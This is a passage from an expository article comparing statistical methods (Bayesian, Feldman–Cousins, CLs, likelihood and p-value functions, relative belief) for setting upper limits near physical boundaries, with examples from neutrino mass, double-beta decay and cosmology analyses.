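The published Bayesian limit is 21% looser than the Feldman–Cousins one. The difference depends mainly on how far the estimate is below zero. At 95%, the two limits are equal when the estimate is zero, and the Bayesian limit is 11% looser when the estimate is half a standard deviation below zero, 28% looser at one standard deviation and 70% looser at two. Comparisons of the methods on different cosmological data can therefore give different percentages without any disagreement about the statistics.

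### Moving the lower edge of the prior

Moving the lower edge of the prior from zero to 0.059 eV raises the Bayesian limit from 0.064 to 0.102 eV, a larger change than switching between the two published methods. Elbers and colleagues' published analysis supports this estimate, because when they include the oscillation results, their 95% limit on the lightest neutrino's mass is 0.023 eV, which corresponds to a sum of 0.103 eV in normal ordering.

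With the prior that starts at zero, the Gaussian approximation gives a 93% posterior probability that the sum of the neutrino masses is below the oscillation minimum. Most of the probability below the 0.064 eV limit is therefore at masses that oscillation experiments have already ruled out. The limit is still useful for testing whether cosmology agrees with those experiments, because it doesn't assume their result. The higher limit is more appropriate for someone who accepts the oscillation minimum and wants to know how heavy neutrinos could be.

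Similarly, the Feldman–Cousins limit is below the minimum because Elbers and colleagues required only that the sum not be negative. Raising the boundary to 0.059 eV raises the limit to 0.083 eV. With that boundary, the limit cannot conflict with the oscillation experiments, whatever the data are, and neither can Bayesian limits from priors that start at or above the minimum.

### Is the tension real?

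The distance between the estimate and the minimum measures the disagreement between cosmology and the oscillation experiments better than any of these limits. In the Gaussian approximation, it is 2.2 standard deviations. If the true sum were 0.059 eV, only 1.5% of repeated experiments would give an estimate this low or lower, and about 2% would give a 95% Feldman–Cousins limit below the true value. This distance doesn't depend on the method used to set the limit, but the choice of method can hide the disagreement. For example, the Lokhov–Tkachov limit of 0.084 eV is above the minimum, so it would look compatible with the oscillation results.

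To measure the disagreement more directly, Elbers and colleagues replace the sum of the neutrino masses with an effective parameter that can be negative. No neutrino has a negative mass, but negative values of the parameter extend the cosmological effect of mass in the opposite direction, including to negative energy densities, so the boundary at zero no longer limits the estimate. The resulting estimate is 3 standard deviations from the minimum sum allowed by oscillation experiments.

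The extended model gives a larger tension than the 2.2 standard deviations from the Gaussian approximation, which only extrapolates from limits on positive masses. The extended model calculates what the data should look like at negative values and removes the influence of a prior that stops at zero. Its result is therefore more informative, although it depends on how one defines a negative effect. Both calculations put the estimate below zero, so the boundary isn't the cause of the tension.

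A difference of 3 standard deviations is hard to dismiss as an ordinary fluctuation, but its cause is unclear. Elbers and colleagues mention unknown systematic errors and new physics that need not involve neutrinos. One candidate is dark energy whose density changes over time, which also fits the DESI and microwave background data better than a constant density does. When they allow the density to change, the 95% limit rises to 0.163 eV and the tension with oscillation data disappears.

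Changing the cosmological model raises the limit by a factor of 2.5, compared with 1.2 for changing the statistical method. Van Dyk argues that such results suggest the model is inadequate. That argument was unconvincing for a single count of zero, but it is more persuasive here because the disagreement is larger and a specific alternative model removes it. But the alternative has more free parameters, which tends to loosen limits, so the higher limit alone isn't evidence for it.

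Fast-moving neutrinos smooth out the distribution of matter on small scales. Neutrino mass limits based on this effect avoid the conflict but are less precise. The strongest such limit in the standard model is 0.193 eV, which neither confirms nor contradicts the preference for low masses.

### A search with almost no background

Neutrinoless double-beta decay is a hypothetical process in which a nucleus emits two electrons and no neutrinos. Observing it would show that neutrinos are their own antiparticles. The GERDA collaboration searched for this decay with germanium detectors and expected less than one background event in the narrow energy range where the signal would appear. It found no signal, and in 2020 it published final frequentist and Bayesian limits on the half-life.

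The decay rate is proportional to the square of an effective neutrino mass, so an upper limit on the rate gives an upper limit on this mass. Theorists disagree about the nuclear physics, which turns each half-life into a range of masses. Aker and colleagues quote 0.079 to 0.180 eV for GERDA's frequentist limit, and scaling this range gives the masses for the Bayesian limits:

| Analysis | 90% lower limit on half-life, in 10²⁶ years | Upper limit on effective mass |
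|---|---|---|
| Flat prior on the decay rate | 1.4 | 0.090–0.204 eV |
| Frequentist | 1.8 | 0.079–0.180 eV |
| Flat prior on the effective mass | 2.3 | 0.070–0.159 eV |

The two Bayesian half-lives differ by a factor of 1.64, close to the factor of 1.70 that the simple counting model predicts for a zero count without background. In that model, a prior flat in the mass is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the signal mean, and it gives a smaller upper limit on s than a prior flat in s does.

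GERDA's frequentist limit equalled the median limit expected without a signal, so luck doesn't explain the differences. They arise because there are few events, so the choice of prior strongly affects the Bayesian limits. The frequentist limit lies between the Bayesian ones, so which approach is stricter depends on the prior.

The two priors give mass limits that differ by only 28%, whereas the nuclear calculations give limits that differ by a factor of 2.3. The masses GERDA has excluded therefore depend more on the nuclear theory than on the statistical method. The method matters more when comparing half-lives from experiments that use the same isotope, since the nuclear uncertainty is the same for each.

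Physicists often compare confidence limits with credible limits. Aker and colleagues, for example, list confidence limits for germanium and xenon next to a credible limit for tellurium. They label each correctly, but a reader would have to go back to the original analyses to find out how much of the difference between the limits comes from the method.

### What the Particle Data Group advises

In its review, the Particle Data Group described Bayesian procedures with flat priors for setting limits on parameters near a physical boundary until 1998, when it recommended the Feldman–Cousins method instead.

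Its current review no longer prescribes a single method, leaving each collaboration to choose. It describes Bayesian limits, Feldman–Cousins intervals, CLs and power constraints, and warns that these approaches can give very different answers for small samples and near boundaries. This is a fair description of the field.

### Conventions by field

Different fields have settled on different methods. The last column below gives the 90% upper limit that each convention would produce for the same Gaussian measurement, one standard deviation below zero:

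| Field | Usual method | Limit for x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collider searches | CLs | 1.15 |
| Neutrino oscillations | Feldman–Cousins | 0.81 |
| Direct neutrino mass (KATRIN) | Lokhov–Tkachov | 1.64 |
| Dark matter (XENONnT) | Feldman–Cousins with a 50% power threshold | 1.64 |
| Double-beta decay | Frequentist or Bayesian, depending on the experiment | varies |
| Cosmology | Bayesian, usually with flat priors | 1.15 |

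The table simplifies each field's practice. For example, the oscillation experiment T2K publishes both Bayesian and frequentist results. Cosmologists usually quote 95% limits, and DESI's Feldman–Cousins limit shows that they are starting to check their Bayesian results with frequentist methods.

Some of these habits reflect the kind of problem each field has. Collider physicists developed CLs for testing many possible signals that their detectors are barely sensitive to. Cosmologists fit many parameters at once, usually with Bayesian sampling, which provides a credible limit on any one parameter with little extra work. Physicists on oscillation experiments want a single method that can set limits and also measure parameters when they find a signal.

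A field might prefer one method for these reasons, but they don't make its limits comparable with those from other fields. For the measurement in the table, the highest limit is twice the lowest. An experiment with Gaussian errors and a fixed background rate would need about four times as much data to double its sensitivity.

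## What can be reported besides a single interval?

An experimenter can report the evidence for every parameter value and let readers choose their own cutoff. In *Inference for bounded parameters*, Fraser, Reid and Wong (2004) recommend reporting both the likelihood function and the p-value function. They object that an interval accepts or rejects each value outright, even though values just inside and just outside an endpoint fit the data almost equally well.

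### The likelihood and the p-value function

For each parameter value, the p-value function gives the probability of a result as low as the observed one or lower. In the Gaussian model it is Φ(x − μ). These are the two functions for x = −1.2, which has a standard 90% upper limit of 0.08:

| μ | Likelihood relative to μ = 0 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 11.5% |
| 0.08 | 0.91 | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 4.5% |
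| 1 | 0.18 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.07% |

The standard limit excludes μ = 0.5, but the evidence against that value is weak, because the measurement is about half as probable at μ = 0.5 as at zero. The first row also shows that the result is rather low even if μ is zero. Readers can calculate both the standard limit and the CLs limit from the p-values.

For a count, Fraser and colleagues give a range of p-values, from the probability of a lower count to the probability of the observed count or lower. If the count is zero, the range runs from 0 to e^(−(s + b)):

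| s | Likelihood relative to s = 0 | Highest p-value, b = 3 | Highest p-value, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.8% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 5.0% |

The likelihood column is the same for every expected background, as critics of the Feldman–Cousins method think the evidence should be. The p-values are 20 times smaller for b = 3 than for b = 0 because the expected background did not appear. A reader who sees only the Feldman–Cousins limit of 1.08 can't tell how much the missing background lowered it.

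Fraser and colleagues also extend the likelihood below zero to check the model. For x = −1.2, the likelihood peaks at μ = −1.2, where it is twice as high as at zero. For a zero count with b = 3, it peaks at s = −3, where it is 20 times as high as at zero. According to *Aspects of likelihood inference* (2013), Fisher suggested calling a value implausible if its likelihood is less than 1/15 of the maximum. By that rule, the zero count casts some doubt on the expected background, although a zero count has a 5% probability when b = 3 and there is no signal, which is not alarmingly low.

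They also object that the individual ends of Feldman–Cousins intervals have no fixed meaning. For x = 2, the 90% interval starts at 0.58. If μ were 0.58, the probability of a result of 2 or more would be 7.8%. For a 90% central interval, that probability is always 5%. The p-value function gives a more direct test for a signal. In a Fermilab search for the top quark, 27 counts were observed where 6.7 ± 2.1 were expected without a signal. Fraser and colleagues put the probability of so high a count without a signal at about 26 in a million.

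Mandelkern had asked statisticians for a better interval, but in his rejoinder he accepted that, at least in ambiguous cases, it may be best to present the likelihood instead of an interval.

### Confidence curves that respect the boundary

Intervals taken from the p-value function can still be empty. In October 2026, Reiersrud and colleagues combined reporting a whole function with Feldman and Cousins's restriction to allowed values. Their confidence curve shows, for each value, the lowest confidence level at which the interval includes it.

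To calculate it, they first compare each μ with the best allowed value:

q(μ) = 2 ln[L(μ_best)/L(μ)].

The height of the curve at μ is the probability of getting a q no larger than the observed one if μ is the true value. For a negative x and μ > 0, this works out as

Φ(√(μ² − 2xμ)) − Φ(x − μ).

For x = −1.2, the curve gives upper limits of 0.20 at 68% confidence, 0.70 at 90%, 0.97 at 95% and 1.54 at 99%. The 90% value is the Feldman–Cousins limit.

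The paper's counting example has 20 events and an estimated background of 30 ± 1. If the analyst ignores the boundary and then cuts the interval at zero, the interval is empty at every level below 94% and runs from 0 to 0.26 at 95%. With the new curve, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 3.77.

However, the curve doesn't show how badly the boundary value fits the data. Its height at μ = 0 is 50% for every negative x. The p-value at μ = 0 is 46% for x = −0.1 and about 3 in ten million for x = −5, so an experimenter should report it as well.

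Reiersrud and colleagues extend the known one-parameter formula to two parameters, one or both of which cannot be negative. For example, if two measurements with unit standard deviations and a correlation of 0.5 give −1 and 1, the best allowed parameter values are 0 and 1.5. If the first parameter is zero, its measurement was too low by 1, and the correlation suggests that the second was too low by 0.5.

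The boundary also changes the cutoff for q above which a 90% region excludes a pair of values. Without boundaries the cutoff is 4.61. If both true values are zero and the correlation is 0.5, the right cutoff is about 3.3, and using 4.61 would give 95% coverage.

Coverage at the 95% confidence level was close to 95% in 100,000 simulated experiments for each setting, with an expected background of 30 in each channel. A simpler approximation was slightly off at low confidence levels. For one Gaussian parameter, the new intervals were on average slightly longer than the cut-off ones when μ was 0 or 0.25, shorter when it was 0.5, 1 or 2, and equally long when it was 5. The paper interprets the shorter intervals as a gain in power, because at the same coverage, intervals that are shorter on average exclude more false values.

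The formulas could save a lot of computing, since analysts usually simulate many experiments at each point of a grid, as KARMEN did. But they rely on a Gaussian approximation, which is poor for a search that expects three events. They also don't yet cover nuisance parameters that are near their own boundaries.

### Relative belief

Evans and Zheng report how much the data change the probability of each value. Their relative belief ratio is

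RB(s) = posterior density at s / prior density at s = L(s) / average of L over the prior.

The data count in favour of values with ratios above 1 and against values with ratios below 1. Evans and Zheng call the set of favoured values the plausible interval. Changing variables doesn't affect the ratio, so a plausible interval for a squared mass converts directly into one for the mass, as Mandelkern wanted.

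For a zero count and an exponential prior with mean M, the average likelihood is proportional to 1/(1 + M), so the plausible interval runs from 0 to ln(1 + M), whatever the background. The upper end is 0.69 for M = 1, 2.40 for M = 10 and 6.91 for M = 1,000. A vaguer prior puts more weight on values that fit badly, which lowers the average likelihood so that more values exceed it. This widens the interval, so a deliberately vague prior is not a safe default.

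For KARMEN's zero count, Evans and Zheng tried 20 priors and got upper ends from 0.73 to 2.74. When they added a later result of 11 events, where 12.3 were expected, the range narrowed to 0.49 to 0.73. They treat the later result as a second experiment, but *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* describes the 11 events as coming from the full data set, including the first run. If so, the update counts the first run twice, and the narrower range is too optimistic.

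Their main objection to Feldman–Cousins intervals is that such an interval can exclude one value while including another that fits the data less well. For a measurement of x = 1.70, the 95% interval is 0.06 to 3.66. It excludes zero but includes 3.6, although the measurement is 1.4 times as probable at zero as at 3.6. Feldman and Cousins would have to accept this, because their method ranks the possible measurements for each parameter value rather than ranking parameter values for the observed measurement.

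Evans and Zheng's numerical comparison is less reliable. They simulate ten runs, each with an expected background of 1 and a true signal of 5, and get 57 events in total. With an exponential prior with a mean of about 3.3, the plausible interval for the signal per run is 3.33 to 6.34 and has a posterior probability of 95.4%. They give the Feldman–Cousins interval with matching coverage as 3.50 to 5.13, with a posterior probability of 69.9%.

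The upper end of 5.13 must be a mistake. A signal of 5.2 per run predicts 62 events in total, and 57 is well within the normal scatter around that. The correct interval is roughly 3.5 to 6.1, with a posterior probability a little over 90%, so the two methods nearly agree here. Evans and Zheng also report that in 29% of simulated sets of ten runs, the Feldman–Cousins interval includes values with evidence against them. If they used the same calculation, that figure is unreliable too.

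Plausible intervals can also have low coverage. With this prior, their guaranteed coverage is 90% for ten runs but only 70% for one. Evans and Zheng recommend choosing the amount of data in advance to control such errors, but this doesn't help an experiment that can't run longer.

### A Bayesian interval with its likelihood

In *Another Look at Confidence Intervals*, Biller and Oser propose publishing the likelihood together with a Bayesian interval and its prior. They would use a flat prior on a suitable variable and plot the likelihood against that variable, so that the curve also shows the shape of the posterior. They would give the interval at two levels, such as 90% and 99%, and say how much it changes with another reasonable prior.

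For 10 events over an expected background of 5, the reported upper limits are 10.4 at 90% and 15.2 at 99%. As a check, a 90% limit of 7.35 is also reported for a prior that is flat in the logarithm of the signal. That limit depends on where the prior is cut off near zero. A cutoff at 0.01 gives about 7.5 and a cutoff at one millionth gives about 6.4, so the cutoff needs to be stated with the limit.

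Comparing results under different priors can reveal an ambiguity that a single interval would hide. Biller and Oser did this with a published likelihood map from SNO, a solar neutrino experiment in Canada. With a prior flat in the logarithm of the difference between two squared neutrino masses, two separate ranges of values remained possible. A prior flat in the difference itself ruled out one of them at the 68% level.

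They prefer a Bayesian interval as the headline result because it usually improves as an experiment collects more data. EXO-200, a search for neutrinoless double-beta decay in xenon, first saw one event in its central energy window, where it expected 4.1. With four times the exposure, it saw 21 and expected 16. The 90% lower limits on the half-life, in units of 10²⁵ years, were:

| Method | First data | Four times the exposure |
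|---|---|---|
| Published likelihood-based limit | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Feldman–Cousins, from the counts | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Flat prior on the rate, from the counts | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The first result was a downward fluctuation and the second an upward one, so the weaker frequentist limits don't mean anything went wrong. But comparing the limits gives a poor idea of which data set was more informative. Biller and Oser could also calculate a Bayesian limit of 1.2 from the second data set because EXO had published its likelihood curve.

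The combined plot has a drawback when there are nuisance parameters. The curve is averaged over these parameters using priors, so it is no longer the likelihood alone. A frequentist who would rather refit the nuisance parameters can't undo the averaging.

### What readers can do with a published likelihood

Combining results is much easier with likelihoods than with limits. For two equally large searches that see no events, multiplying the likelihoods gives the combined flat-prior limit of 1.15 events per search. A reader with only the two Feldman–Cousins limits, 1.08 and 2.44, could not calculate this. Readers can also multiply the likelihood by their own prior.

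*Publishing statistical models* (Cranmer, Kraml and colleagues, 2021) explains that the likelihood isn't enough for every purpose. Neyman's construction, for example, also needs the probabilities of results that did not occur. The paper recommends publishing the full statistical model and the data, with any simpler likelihood as a supplement.

The full model also prevents double counting. Suppose two experiments each have a statistical error of 1 and use the same background estimate, which adds another error of 1. Multiplying their published likelihoods would treat all the errors as independent and give a combined error of 1.0, but the correct value is 1.22 because averaging doesn't reduce the shared error.

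A model can even let readers test a theory that the original experiment did not consider. Gärtner (2025), in *Accelerating Discovery*, reanalysed the Belle II experiment's measurement of a B meson decaying into a kaon and two neutrinos. The measured rate was 2.7 standard deviations from the standard prediction. Gärtner reweighted the simulated events as if the decay produced a single unknown particle instead of the two neutrinos. The best fit gave this particle a mass of 2.1 GeV and was preferred to the standard prediction at 3.0 standard deviations. A limit on the original decay rate would not have been enough for this test, because a different theory changes the energies of the particles and therefore how many events the detector records.

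### Why single limits persist

In the simplest counting model, publishing all this takes two numbers, n and b. A large collider analysis is much harder to publish. A complete model can have hundreds to thousands of nuisance parameters, and for years experimenters stored these models in files that only one software package could read. They also worried that outsiders would misuse the models. Physicists at the CERN workshop in 2000 agreed that experiments should publish likelihoods, but there is still no consistent format for doing so, according to *HS3* (Burgard, Schulz and colleagues, 2026).

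Experience since then has weakened the second objection. ATLAS had published eight full models in a readable text format by mid-2021, and Burgard and colleagues report that the feared problems, such as spurious discoveries, did not occur. Their proposed standard, HS3, lets different programs read the same model, and two independent programs gave closely matching results for a published ATLAS likelihood. However, most analyses by CMS, the other general-purpose experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, still use components that HS3 cannot represent.

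Most readers will look at the headline number, even when the reporting format is good. Biller and Oser accept that abstracts and tables need a short summary, so they propose reporting a standard interval as well as the likelihood. The KARMEN case supports their view. Its count and expected background were public in 1998, so anyone could have written down the likelihood. But exclusion plots based on its first limit circulated widely and, in Biller and Oser's view, made its constraints look much stronger than they were.
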